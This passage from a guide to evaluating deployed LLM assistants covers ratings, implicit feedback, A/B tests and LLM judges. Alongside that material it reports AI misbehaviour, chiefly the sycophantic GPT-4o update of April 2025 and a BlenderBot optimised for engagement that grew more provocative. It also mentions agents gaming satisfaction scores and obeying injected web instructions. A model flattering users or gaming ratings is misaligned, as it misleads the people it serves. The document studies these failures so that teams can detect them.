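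Some teams track how often the model apologises, which they take as a sign that it isn't answering confidently. This rate is simple to measure but easily distorted. The retailer could cut it to almost nothing by telling the assistant not to apologise, and a correct refusal of a late return would count against the assistant if it included a polite apology.

One team used its customers to check an LLM judge. The product showed them the judge's score for a response, asked whether they agreed, and let them give their own. The team received both scores without reading the customer's text, and treated a difference as a sign that the prompt needed work, though a difference doesn't show which score is right. Customers who see the judge's score first may give one closer to it, as labellers do when they see a model's suggestions, so asking for the customer's score first would be safer.

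The same team planned to measure how much users changed the model's text before sending it. This would reveal heavy rewriting, but the size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. Changing "60 days" to "30 days" alters one character and corrects a serious error, while an employee who rewrites the whole greeting may only be expressing a preference.

In the survey, 58.1% of respondents had tried developing new measures of this kind, and nearly all of them found the measures at least somewhat useful. Yet 30.3% agreed that measures from live use give weak signals about output quality. Both views are reasonable, because a team can use a weak signal to notice a sudden change even if it can't use that signal to establish how good the product is.

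### How ratings mislead

Suppose the retailer adds thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to its assistant. Of the month's 50,000 conversations, 40,000 go well and 10,000 go badly. If 0.5% of satisfied customers click thumbs up and 2% of dissatisfied customers click thumbs down, the team receives 200 of each. The approval rate is 50%, although 80% of conversations go well.

A designer then makes the thumbs-up button easier to reach, and satisfied customers start to click it 1% of the time. The team now receives 400 thumbs up and 200 thumbs down, so approval rises to 67% even though the assistant hasn't changed.

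The reason is that the ratio of clicks mixes two quantities:

thumbs up / thumbs down = (good conversations / bad conversations) × (click rate when satisfied / click rate when dissatisfied)

The ratio was 4 × 0.25 = 1 before the redesign and 4 × 0.5 = 2 after it. The team can observe only the ratio, so it can't tell which factor changed.

If the retailer had left the button alone and made its planned improvement to the assistant, 42,000 conversations would have been good and 8,000 bad. Customers would have given 210 thumbs up and 160 thumbs down, an approval rate of 57%. Approval would have risen by seven points with 2,000 fewer bad conversations, but moving the button raised it by 17 points without improving the assistant. With a month of clicks for each version, the 95% margin of error on a difference in approval is also about seven points, so the team could easily miss the real improvement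 but would almost certainly notice the increase caused by moving the button.

Reporting the clicks separately makes this mistake less likely. The redesign leaves thumbs down at 4 per 1,000 conversations, while the real improvement cuts them to 3.2. This comparison still depends on dissatisfied customers clicking as often as before.

At Adobe, Maharaj and colleagues found that early customers of an assistant for a business data platform gave explicit feedback on 24% of interactions. That is far more feedback than the retailer gets, but it was uneven. Two of the ten customer organisations gave none, and among the other eight, the positive share of ratings ranged from 11% to 68%. Some organisations may have asked harder questions than others, or their users may have had different rating habits.

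In Adobe's results, 45% of the ratings were positive, but about 30% of the feedback came from one user. The share of positive ratings from everyone else could be anywhere from 21%, if that user always clicked thumbs up, to 64%, if that user always clicked thumbs down. Luo and Gao cite these results as a reason not to rely on direct feedback as the main measure of quality at Meta.

Sparse feedback can still help a team find faults. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) describes an internal assistant at the chip company NVIDIA that serves more than 30,000 employees. In three months, the team collected 495 negative samples, about one for every 60 employees, and used feedback to guide improvements. The team couldn't reliably estimate user satisfaction from those samples, but 495 possible failures are enough for a first round of manual review.

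### Reading satisfaction from conversations

Many people who never press a feedback button give their opinion in their next message. Microsoft describes these messages as a new category of feedback, alongside clicks, ratings and surveys. Its researchers developed a method called SPUR to interpret them. Lin, Neville and colleagues tested SPUR on the company's Bing Copilot assistant in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (2024).

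SPUR has three steps. First, GPT-4 reads conversations that users have rated thumbs up or thumbs down, and lists up to three signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in each. It then condenses these into ten signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and ten of dissatisfaction, such as asking the same thing repeatedly. Finally, it reads unrated conversations, decides which signs are present, and scores each of those from 1 to 10 for how much it probably affects the user's overall satisfaction. SPUR then subtracts the dissatisfaction total from the satisfaction total.

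After learning from about 400 rated conversations, SPUR predicted other users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings with an F1 score of 0.75, weighted by how common each rating was. GPT-4 scored 0.68 without the list of signs, and a simple statistical model scored 0.73. The gain is modest, but a team can see which signs led to a score. The signs depend on the product, so the retailer would need to derive its own list. For a booking chatbot, eight of the ten signs of dissatisfaction, including failed bookings, were different from Copilot's.

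SPUR learns from users who clicked thumbs up or down, so it may be less accurate for the much larger group who did not. That group's conversations have no ratings to check it against. This seems to matter, because in a week of live data, Copilot's users gave more of their positive feedback through thumbs and more of their negative feedback in messages. Counting only thumbs would have given too favourable a picture.

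Users' messages can be just as misleading. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 conversations from two public collections of chat logs. More than half of the users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative, but they counted as negative any message that rephrased a request or asked for something missing, such as a label on a chart. Long conversations also overrepresent unhappy users, because people who got a good first answer have often left.

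Praise was rare and sometimes went to bad answers. In one collection, people often praised a model for complying when they tried to get harmful content from it. The retailer has a milder version of this problem. A customer who gets a refund three months after the deadline will probably be delighted, and a team that took their thanks as proof of a good answer would encourage the assistant to break the refund policy.

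Detecting feedback automatically is also difficult. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. A current model would probably do better, but the team should test it against human labels, as it would any other LLM judge.

*Learning through Discernment* (2026) handles unclear messages in two steps. A model first decides whether the user has given a clear verdict on the result. Sarcasm, silence, thanks for the effort and moving on without comment don't count. It then scores only clear verdicts, from 0 for a wrong result to 100 for an exactly right one. The retailer could use the same rule to avoid counting "thanks for trying" as a success.

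Researchers disagree about how useful this feedback is for improving answers. Liu and colleagues trained models on answers that a stronger model had rewritten to address users' complaints. This helped on a benchmark of short questions but not on one of longer, harder questions, and they concluded that the feedback was noisy.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply that the feedback is useful but LLM judges don't detect its benefit. They introduced errors into good answers, for example by deleting the condition that limits which accounts a database command removes. They then asked models to improve the answers with and without a simulated complaint. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with the complaint and 86.3% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9% with it and 42.7% without it.

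Next, they selected the cases in which only the version written with the complaint had fixed the error. A stronger Gemini model, which had not seen the complaint, then chose the better version. It picked the corrected answer in 81% of the small model's cases but only 55% of the large model's. For real complaints, the figures were 54% and 34%. These results are less certain because a model also decided which answers had fixed the error, and its verdicts on real complaints agreed poorly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24, against 0.81 for the invented errors). Still, a team that asks a judge whether a complaint led to a better answer should show it the complaint.

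Implicit signals become riskier when a team optimises for them. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), Pang, Roller and colleagues used 3.1 million messages that people had sent to BlenderBot, an early Meta chatbot, to train programs to predict how users would react. They then had BlenderBot write 20 possible replies each time and picked the one with the best predicted reaction.

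When researchers picked BlenderBot replies that were likely to get any response at all, the share of controversial replies rose from 17% to 24.5%, and the share of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. Users also keep replying when they are provoked. When the researchers picked replies likely to get a joyful response, the controversial share fell to 8.5% and the unfriendly share to 6%. BlenderBot is long out of date, but teams can still make the same mistake. In 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a ChatGPT update that was too flattering.

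### What users cannot judge

Users can't report errors they don't recognise. An early version of Adobe's assistant was wrong more than half the time, but its users did not seem to think so in surveys and feedback sessions. Maharaj and colleagues responded by sorting errors by how users experience them. The mildest are answers that look wrong but that the user can fix, for instance by rephrasing the question. Answers that look wrong and that the user can't fix are more serious. The worst are wrong answers that look right, because people act on them and lose trust in the product when they find out.

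Thumbs ratings and complaints mostly capture the first two kinds. If the retailer's assistant wrongly tells a customer that she has 60 days to return a coat, she may click thumbs up and leave. The team would then record a success, and she would discover the mistake only when the shop refused the coat on day 45.

Adobe tried to make more of these errors visible by explaining answers to users. If the retailer showed the relevant policy sentence beside each answer, more customers would notice mistakes and complain. Complaints could then rise even as wrong answers did less harm, so the team should not treat the rise as a reason to remove the explanations.

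Users can also misjudge a product's effect on their own work. In 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced software developers, who completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, but afterwards they believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

AI tools have improved a great deal since then. In February 2026, METR reported early results from a follow-up that suggested a speed-up, but it considered the estimates unreliable, partly because many developers had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. The original result is therefore a poor guide to whether current tools save time, but it is still good evidence that users can misjudge whether a tool helps or hinders them.

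Emotional effects may be even harder to judge. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times: with no assigned role, as a close friend and as a therapist. Both roles made the replies more soothing. The friend more often endorsed the writer's view of what happened and who was to blame. The therapist did this less often and more often offered another way to see the situation.

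Ninety-four adults recruited online rated a sample of the replies. They found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, with average ratings of 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. By majority vote, they noticed only 18 of 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained raters had both identified. Because there were so few instances, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%.

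These adults were judging replies to other people's posts, so the study did not test what people notice when they are upset about their own lives. It also did not measure whether endorsement harmed anyone, and someone who has been treated unfairly may need to hear that they were. Even the trained raters agreed only moderately about endorsement, with a kappa of 0.40. The study shows that two replies can get similar helpfulness ratings while differing in a way a product team may care about. A team building a companion or coaching product should define such behaviour and check for it separately. Two LLM judges agreed fairly well with the trained raters' average, so a judge could do some of the checking.

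### When the user is right and the engineers are wrong

Sometimes the team sees a failure that the user doesn't. One practitioner described to van der Maden and colleagues think-aloud sessions for a voice interface for cars. The interface would do something only roughly related to the request, which the engineers saw as a bug, but the user would be delighted because "It just did what I wanted."

The engineers compared the action with the request as they understood it, while the user compared it with the result they wanted. A transcript alone would probably not have revealed this difference. Suppose a customer of the retailer asks to exchange a coat for a larger size. The assistant refunds the coat and places a new order, and the team's code-based check reports a failure because the system has no record of an exchange. If the customer gets the right coat at the same price, the check is too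 narrow.

Customers are the best judges of what they were trying to do and whether they managed it, but the team still has to check the facts, the effects on other people and whether the retailer allows the action. A shortcut that delights one customer might charge the next for a second delivery, or leave someone without the money until the refund arrives.

### Designing feedback that a team can use

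Even a small amount of feedback can guide repairs if somebody reads and sorts it. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes an agent that works inside electronic health records (EHR). Its team sorted 107 comments from clinicians into five themes. The largest was failures to generate commands, at 39%. The team made a series of fixes, and complaints about the agent confusing speakers almost disappeared. Between September and December, error reports fell from 78.6% to 30.0% of the feedback.

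That pattern is consistent with successful repairs, but the percentages could come from as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December. They are also shares of the feedback, not of the agent's work, so they would also have fallen if frustrated clinicians had stopped commenting.

To estimate satisfaction, a team should choose whom to ask instead of waiting for volunteers. Suppose the retailer sends a one-question survey to 1,000 randomly chosen customers, and 340 of the 400 who reply (85%) say their problem is solved. The usual 95% margin of error is 3.5 points, but it doesn't account for the 600 who didn't reply. The true figure for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 34%, if none of the 600 had their problem solved, to 94%, if all of them did.

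The team can narrow this range by phoning 60 of those 600 at random. If it reaches them all and 45 (75%) say that their problem is solved, the estimate for the whole group is

0.4 × 85% + 0.6 × 75% = 79%

The margin is now about seven points instead of 3.5, but the estimate covers people who ignored the survey as well as those who answered it.

A few other rules make feedback easier to interpret and act on:

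1. Ask about something the user knows, at a time when they know it. "Is your problem solved?" is a better question than "Was this answer correct?", and for a refund it should wait until the money is due.
2. Offer a short menu of reasons after a bad rating, with a space for comments. If many people choose "something else", read their comments and change the menu.
3. Keep the buttons and wording the same while comparing versions. Report positive ratings, negative ratings and total conversations separately, and limit how much one person can contribute to the totals.
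4. Save what an investigator will need, such as the version of the prompt, the documents retrieved and the actions taken. Tell users what the product stores with their feedback, and remove personal details that the investigator doesn't need.
5. Separate faults from preferences and from complaints about policy. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. In the real conversations they studied, a model judged that only 48% of the critical feedback would apply to everyone who asked the same question.
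6. Turn each confirmed fault into a test case, and write the criterion from the complaint. If a customer reports that a promised refund never arrived, the test should look for the payment, because a more apologetic answer would not have helped her.

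## Live experiments, and what to do when the methods disagree

Customer feedback can't establish that a product change caused an improvement. If the retailer releases its changed assistant in late January, repeat contacts will probably fall anyway because the Christmas returns are over. An A/B test avoids this problem by running both versions at the same time, so a busy season or a courier strike affects both about equally.

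### Setting up an A/B test

The retailer should assign each customer, rather than each conversation, to one version. Otherwise, a customer who gets a wrong answer on Monday and asks again on Thursday might get a different version, and the team could not tell which one had caused the problem.

The team also needs to choose one main outcome before the test starts. Comparing two identical versions on 20 unrelated outcomes would give a 64% chance of at least one "significant" difference. The retailer chooses repeat contact within a week.

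A product can improve on a single outcome in unwelcome ways. Gupta and colleagues point out that a support agent can raise its satisfaction scores by handing difficult or frustrated customers to human staff, so Nubank also tracks the share of problems solved without staff. The retailer can guard against this by setting limits that stop the test, for example if the new version pays a refund larger than the purchase price or raises the share of conversations handed to staff by three percentage points.

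Suppose 32% of customers contact support again after a failed conversation and 7% after a good one. With a 20% failure rate, 12% of all customers come back. Cutting the failure rate to 16% lowers this only to 11%, because most customers with a failed conversation don't return within the week. To detect that fall with 95% confidence and 80% power, the team needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.11 × 0.89) / (0.12 − 0.11)² ≈ 16,000

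conversations per version, or about 19 days of traffic for both. It then has to wait another week to see whether the last customers come back. An LLM judge grading the live conversations would need less than four days of traffic, provided it made the same errors on both versions.

The test takes longer if customers return often, because conversations with the same customer tend to be similar, so each one adds less information. If every customer had two conversations whose outcomes had a correlation of 0.2, the team would need 20% more conversations, or about 23 days of traffic.

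The team should wait for the planned end before judging the main outcome. If it compared two equally good versions every day for 19 days and stopped at the first significant difference, it would wrongly declare a winner about one time in four. It can stop early if a version crosses a limit on harm, because stopping a safe version by mistake loses only some time.

Faulty records can also ruin a test. One Microsoft practitioner told Nahar and colleagues that his team audits its A/B tests to confirm that the product records behaviour correctly. A simple check is to count the customers in each group. If a 50–50 split produces 16,000 in one group and 15,500 in the other, chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one in 200 tests. The new version may be crashing before it saves some conversations, and those are probably the ones the team most needs to see.

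### Releasing in stages

A staged release limits how many people a bad version can hurt. All the Microsoft teams that Nahar and colleagues interviewed use one, releasing each new version to a series of audiences, called rings, that starts with Microsoft's own staff. One team learned from its earliest ring that a feature was "pretty buggy". Another has a group of customers try new versions early, under a confidentiality agreement, and report problems.

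Staff and volunteers are useful for finding faults, but they differ from ordinary customers, so their results can't replace an A/B test. A team can find faults and run an A/B test at the same time by choosing the first customers at random. Nubank started each version of its card-delivery agent at 1% of traffic and then increased the share. During this rollout, it watched satisfaction, error rates and how often the agent passed customers to staff.

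How long to stay at each stage depends on the failure the team fears. At 1% of traffic, the retailer's new version would handle about 17 conversations a day. If it gave an unjustified refund in one conversation out of 200, the chance of at least one such refund would be only 8% in a day at 1% of traffic, but 95% in a week at 5%. Even if one occurred, the team would miss it unless code checked every payment.

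### What a live test misses

Some harms are too rare to show up in a comparison of averages. Suppose the new version misstates a customer's legal rights in one conversation out of 10,000. The 16,000 conversations in its half of the test would contain 1.6 such mistakes on average, with a 20% chance of containing none. After a full release, the same fault would affect five customers a month.

Other effects appear too late for the test to measure. A customer who is wrongly told that she has 60 days to return a coat may not find out until long after the test has ended. Pan and colleagues describe a similar delay with an agent that handles insurance approvals for medical treatment. Its team learns of mistakes only through consequences such as financial losses or delays for patients.

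Live tests, like ratings, can favor a product that pleases people when it shouldn't. For example, an assistant that approved every late refund would probably get higher ratings and fewer repeat contacts.

### How well offline scores predict live results

A team could release changes much faster if offline scores reliably predicted A/B test results. At Microsoft, 49.7% of respondents agreed that offline and online metrics differ significantly.

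One cause is that users adapt. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that people change their prompts to suit the model, and concludes that a comparison on a fixed set of prompts isn't enough to predict an A/B test. The retailer's customers may have learned to send the old assistant short questions. If the new one handles long messages better, they may start describing three problems at once, and no stored conversation would test that.

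The model may also answer differently when it has information about the user. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) tested models on exam questions with and without a simulated user's chat history. On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer with the history that it never gave in ten attempts without it. Overall scores varied by about as much as the gap between the first and fifth models on a public ranking.

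Published comparisons of offline and live results are mixed. At Nubank, the two tended to improve together across versions of the card-delivery agent, but the relationship differed greatly between agents. The best card-delivery versions cut offline failures by 20 to 25 percentage points and raised satisfaction by 37. The debt agent cut offline failures by only 3.5 points but raised satisfaction by 40. The credit-limit agent cut two kinds of failure by 11 and 15 points but raised satisfaction by only 4.5. Each agent had its own offline tests and starting point, so a team can't use one product's results to predict how much another will gain.

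The largest comparison comes from Meta. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether a user would start a new session within six hours of a conversation. They scored each version of an assistant on 4,832 fixed cases, then derived a formula from past experiments to convert score differences into changes in engagement over a week. The formula also used other information, such as whether the new model belonged to a more or less capable class than the old one.

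The fixed formula was then tested on 113 comparisons from eight later A/B tests. The raw score predicted a clear rise or fall in 72 of them. It was right in 24, but in 31 the change went the opposite way. The formula predicted a clear rise or fall in 75 and was right in 58. In the other 17, the A/B test found no clear change.

Nearly all of this improvement came from comparisons between models of different capability. When both versions used the same class of model, as in the retailer's planned change, the raw score was right in 23 of 40 predictions and the formula in 25 of 42. That is enough to help a team set priorities for testing, which is the only use Li and colleagues recommend, but a team that released on this evidence alone would often be disappointed. Li and colleagues planned the analysis after the results were known, and they keep most of the formula secret, so outsiders can't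 check it.

On another set of comparisons, the formula had an F1 score of 72.4%, while the best of five other offline evaluators in use at Meta, some of them model-based judges, reached 46.7%. The other evaluators may have scored lower partly because they measured quality rather than engagement, and a better answer doesn't necessarily bring users back sooner.

Schultzberg (2026) explains in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* that before skipping an A/B test, a team needs to check whether past changes that improved the offline score also improved the live outcome. A judge's agreement with people about individual answers isn't enough. After that check, the team can release changes with a large enough offline gain, drop those with a large enough loss, and test the rest.

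Schultzberg, at Spotify, illustrates the rule with a hypothetical support agent whose offline results explain 60% of the variation in live effects. If the team accepts a 10% risk that a released change has no benefit or does harm, it can decide some cases without an A/B test, releasing changes that raise the offline score by at least 2.94 percentage points and dropping those that lower it by at least 3.02. About 80% of changes would still need a test.

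A team needs a long history of past changes to learn the right thresholds. In Schultzberg's simulations with 100 past changes, one team in five would have had an error rate above its 5% target. The retailer would need more than five years to run 100 tests of 19 days one after another. Even a team with enough history should keep sending a random share of apparently safe changes to an A/B test. Otherwise, it would never find out if the offline score stopped predicting live results.

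Schultzberg also tried the rule on 183 headline experiments from the news site Upworthy. An LLM judge rated how clearly each headline described its article, and the live experiments measured clicks. The ratings were precise but explained only about 2% of the variation in click effects, so under the rule, every headline needed an A/B test. A more precise judge would not have helped, because it would still have rated clarity, and a clear headline may give readers less reason to click.

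Some companies sell LLM judges that they say can predict the winner of an A/B test between two web pages. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) warns that the changed page won most of the tests in public collections. A judge that always picks the changed page can therefore be right 75% to 85% of the time without providing useful information. A buyer should ask how often the judge was right on tests that the changed page lost.

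### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, although some of its expert testers felt uneasy about it. The company withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

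Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests of the model's personality, general usefulness, and skills such as mathematics and coding. It also ran safety tests, and experts tried the model informally, which the company calls "vibe checks". Finally, it ran a small A/B test that measured thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and usage patterns.

OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy during this testing, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process. It had to choose between the positive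 results and the testers' unease, and it released the update.

OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding their answers when they score well on several signals. This update also added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

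The A/B test was therefore less independent than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs up and then counted thumbs up as one sign that the model was better. A retailer that trained its assistant on customer ratings would have the same problem.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI post from the same week, says that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. It also says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

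OpenAI also promised to change its release process. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. Problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, could now block a release even if the A/B test looked good. It would also announce small updates, having thought this one too subtle to need an announcement.

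These posts are OpenAI's own account, written within days of the event, and they give no figures for the tests. They describe only one occasion on which uneasy testers were right, and don't report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so the episode can't establish how reliable such feelings are. It is better evidence that several tests can give favourable results and all miss the same problem, since neither the offline tests nor the A/B test was designed to detect sycophancy.

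### Judges and reviewers together at Meta

A team can also combine methods before reaching a final verdict. In the system that Luo and Gao describe for Meta's business agents, an LLM judge and a human reviewer label each sampled conversation separately. If they agree, their label stands. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasons, then decides.

Luo and Gao compared this workflow with the judge alone and reviewers alone for two agents. They used each method to decide whether the customer's task had been completed, so precision and recall here refer to completed tasks, not failures.

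| Agent | Method | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Judge alone | 66.7% | 53.8% | 75.6% |
| A | Reviewers alone | 51.3% | 73.1% | 67.9% |
| A | Both | 71.4% | 76.9% | 82.1% |
| B | Judge alone | 55.8% | 68.6% | 75.0% |
| B | Reviewers alone | 56.1% | 51.4% | 75.0% |
| B | Both | 67.6% | 71.4% | 81.7% |

The combination was the most accurate for both agents, but Luo and Gao give no sample sizes or confidence intervals. For agent A, the smallest sample that fits all nine percentages is 78 conversations, 26 of them with completed tasks. If that was the sample, the judge was correct on 59 conversations, the reviewers on 53 and the combination on 64. Compared with the judge alone, the combination would have corrected at least six mistakes and added at least one. Even a split as uneven as six to one would occur by chance about one time in eight if the two methods were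 equally good. The gain over the reviewers alone, 11 conversations, is harder to attribute to chance.

Accuracy also understates how well the reviewers did. With those numbers, the net detection rate for completed tasks would be 0.40 for the judge, 0.38 for the reviewers and 0.62 for both together. The judge and the reviewers were about equally informative but made different mistakes. The judge missed many completed tasks, while the reviewers counted many incomplete ones as complete. With agent B, the reviewers missed more of the completed tasks than the judge did, so a team can't assume that people and judges will err in the same directions from one agent to the next.

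Some of the benefit probably came from the stronger reviewer, who would have helped even without a judge. To separate the judge's effect from the reviewer's, Meta could have had two ordinary reviewers label each conversation and sent their disagreements to the same stronger reviewer. Mistakes that the judge and the first reviewer share also go uncorrected unless a later audit catches them.

The better method can depend on the question. In Meta's final audit, the judge had a net detection rate of 0.69 for information the merchant had failed to supply, compared with 0.55 for the human-led workflow. For failures by the agent itself, the workflow's rate was 0.61 and the judge's was 0.55. Luo and Gao suggest that software may be well suited to searching a merchant's records systematically, but these differences have no confidence intervals either.

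### A procedure for disagreement

Suppose the retailer's judge and experts both find that the new assistant fails in 16% of conversations, down from 20% for the old one. But in the A/B test, 12.1% of customers using the new assistant contact support again, compared with 12.0% of those using the old one. With 16,000 conversations in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.7 percentage points, so repeat contacts probably did not fall by the expected one point. The team can investigate in five steps.

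1. **Check that both methods measure the same construct.** The judge and the experts assess whether the assistant handled the conversation correctly. Repeat contact reflects whether the customer still had a problem afterwards. Both results could be right. Li and colleagues also start with this question when an offline score fails to predict a live result, because no later adjustment can repair a score that measures the wrong thing.

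2. **Check the sample.** The offline cases may come from a quiet month and the A/B test from a busy one, or the repeat-contact figure may leave out customers who phoned. The team should also check whether chance could explain the disagreement, since many apparent conflicts are only two imprecise estimates.

3. **Read the conflicting cases.** The team takes 50 conversations that the judge passed but after which the customer came back, and mixes them with 50 that the judge passed and after which the customer did not. A reader who doesn't know which are which notes anything unusual. Suppose the new assistant promised a refund "within three days" in 20 of the first group and only two of the second. Without the second group, the reader could not tell whether such promises were simply common.

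4. **Find out which method could see the deciding fact.** The payment records reveal that refunds take a week. Neither the judge nor the experts had those records, so they passed the promise, but the customers noticed when the money didn't arrive. The team should correct the promise, give the judge the real payment times and correct the affected labels.

5. **Let the stakes decide who has the last word.** If the evidence still conflicts, the team should give more weight to the method that could detect the more serious harm.

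The fourth step can reveal a fault in the product, the judge, the human labels or the written guideline. Meta responds to disagreements by retraining reviewers, revising the guideline or improving the judge, depending on the cause. On one product, reviewers were finding only 24% of the cases where a merchant's information was missing, and after an investigation they found 81%. Luo and Gao caution that this was a recovery from one incident, not a controlled test of the procedure.

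The live test won't always capture the fact that should settle a disagreement. If thumbs-down ratings rise because the new assistant correctly refuses late returns, the ratings accurately reflect customers' disappointment, but the head of support decides whether the policy should change. If an A/B test favours a version that a lawyer says misstates customers' rights, the lawyer should be able to stop the release, because customer satisfaction doesn't make the statement correct.

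Each week the retailer delays a good change, its customers have about 470 avoidable bad conversations. The delay may be worth accepting if the feared harm is serious or hard to undo, but a vague objection should not block a release indefinitely.

The team can turn the objection into a test. Suppose a tester feels the new assistant gives in too easily, and the team defines this as "accepts a customer's false claim about the policy". If the old version does this in 10% of conversations where a customer makes such a claim, and the new one in 30%, about 60 of these conversations per version are enough to detect the difference. Reading them all would take ten hours.

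## Turning an improvised toolkit into a maintained one

The retailer will need to rerun its test of whether the product accepts false claims at the next release. If the tester keeps the test conversations in her own spreadsheet and then changes jobs, her colleagues will have to start over. Many teams' evaluation tools are similarly fragile. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, of whom 11 were trying to turn informal habits into something reusable. Most of those 11 had not got as far as they wanted.

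### What teams build

The simplest toolkit is a spreadsheet of prompts and scores, like the one the designer of the creative writing assistant used to rate each character out of ten. Others in the same study went further. A marketing specialist's intern built a platform where interior designers scored a retail product. A researcher at an educational company kept a library of prompts in a shared document, hoping to turn his taste into criteria he could update. The maker of case management software wrote "metrics cards", which give each measure a single definition across all its products. Another company collected questions with correct answers and wrote instructions for the people rating its product's replies.

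Pan and colleagues found that teams in fields as different as human resources and computer infrastructure built question-and-answer sets in much the same way, starting with a set of approved answers, then collecting users' interactions and having experts review the additions. Developers also borrow from ordinary software testing. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) reviewed code repositories for AI agents and found mostly conventional regression tests. It found much less systematic testing of whether an agent oversteps its permissions, obeys instructions hidden in a web page or goes wrong over several steps.

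Improvised toolkits decay when nobody on the team is responsible for them. The Microsoft engineer whose dashboard lost two weeks of data could not repair it because another team owned it and nobody on her team fully understood how it worked. In the survey by Nahar and colleagues, 43.1% of respondents reported similar problems with their evaluation infrastructure. An intern's platform is at even greater risk because the intern will eventually leave the team.

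Results also become hard to compare. If the designer gave a character eight out of ten in March and seven in May, the prompt may have got worse, or she may have become stricter. She could find out by scoring the March output again, but only if she had kept it along with the prompt and the model's name. Only six of the 19 practitioners described documenting their methods for later use, and one of the six said that "people are not used to documenting things". If only the designer understands her spreadsheet, her colleagues can't use it after she leaves.

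### Results that nobody can act on

Even a well-maintained toolkit can produce results that lead to no changes. Seventeen of the 19 practitioners had this problem. Van der Maden and colleagues call it the results-actionability gap and give two main causes.

Some findings are too vague to act on. One team asked a young Black woman to try its training chatbot, and she found it "really patronizing". The team had not noticed this and agreed with her, but did not know whether to change the chatbot's tone, its assigned character or the length of its answers. A designer of municipal services described the same problem with scores, saying a result of 4.6 out of ten was very hard to improve on without knowing what had caused it.

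Other findings are specific, but the team can't trace them to a cause. A data scientist described failures that came from a combination of six parts of a system, so his team had to develop separate tests to diagnose them. Another asked, "Which dials do I change?" With older machine learning systems, it was often clearer what to do. For example, if an alert showed that incoming data had changed, the team retrained the model on newer data.

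The researcher at the case management company asked her colleagues, who had agreed to measure groundedness, what they would do if the score came back as 0.5. The best answer she got was that they would "monitor for trends". When she asked whether they would withdraw the product over a bad score, nobody replied. Her colleagues had not agreed that any score would require them to act, so better tracing would not have helped her.

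If the retailer got the same score, it could trace the cause by reading some of the unsupported answers. Suppose it reads 40. In 22 cases, the policy covers the question but the retrieval step didn't fetch the right sentence. In nine, the assistant had the right sentence but contradicted it or added to it. In six, no sentence in the policy covers the question, and in three the judge was wrong. The team then pastes the right sentence into the prompt for the 22 retrieval failures and runs them again. If 18 come out right, better retrieval could fix up to 18 of the 40, and the other four retrieval failures need another change as well.

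To score retrieval separately from the written answer, a team must know which sentence should have supported each answer. Commey therefore recommends recording the correct source document with each test case.

### Three strategies, tried on the retailer

Van der Maden and colleagues propose three strategies to close the gap, based on the more successful teams in their study and on earlier research. They did not test whether teams that adopt these strategies act on more of their results.

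They advise planning the evaluation together with the product. For each part of the product, the team writes down the likeliest failure, how it would notice and what it could adjust as a first repair. For the retrieval step, the retailer might write "fetches last year's policy; code compares the document's date with the policy in force; remove old documents from the index". This works for failures the team can foresee, but it probably would not have helped with the patronising chatbot.

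The evidence for planning ahead is also weaker than it first appears. The researchers cite a software engineer whose team had its tools in place before building the product, but in the passage they quote, he describes what a team should do. He also said that his own evaluation was "definitely not in a place where it's been formalized".

The second strategy is to make sense of results throughout development. The team keeps a shared log, meets for half an hour each week to update the criteria, and has experts explain failures as well as mark them. The retailer's head of support gave such an explanation when she said that the shop refunds gifts as store credit. With five people, the meeting would take 2.5 working hours a week. One team reported that keeping such records had saved it weeks. The researchers also say that a team's tenth project will take a fraction of the evaluation effort of its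 first. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it.

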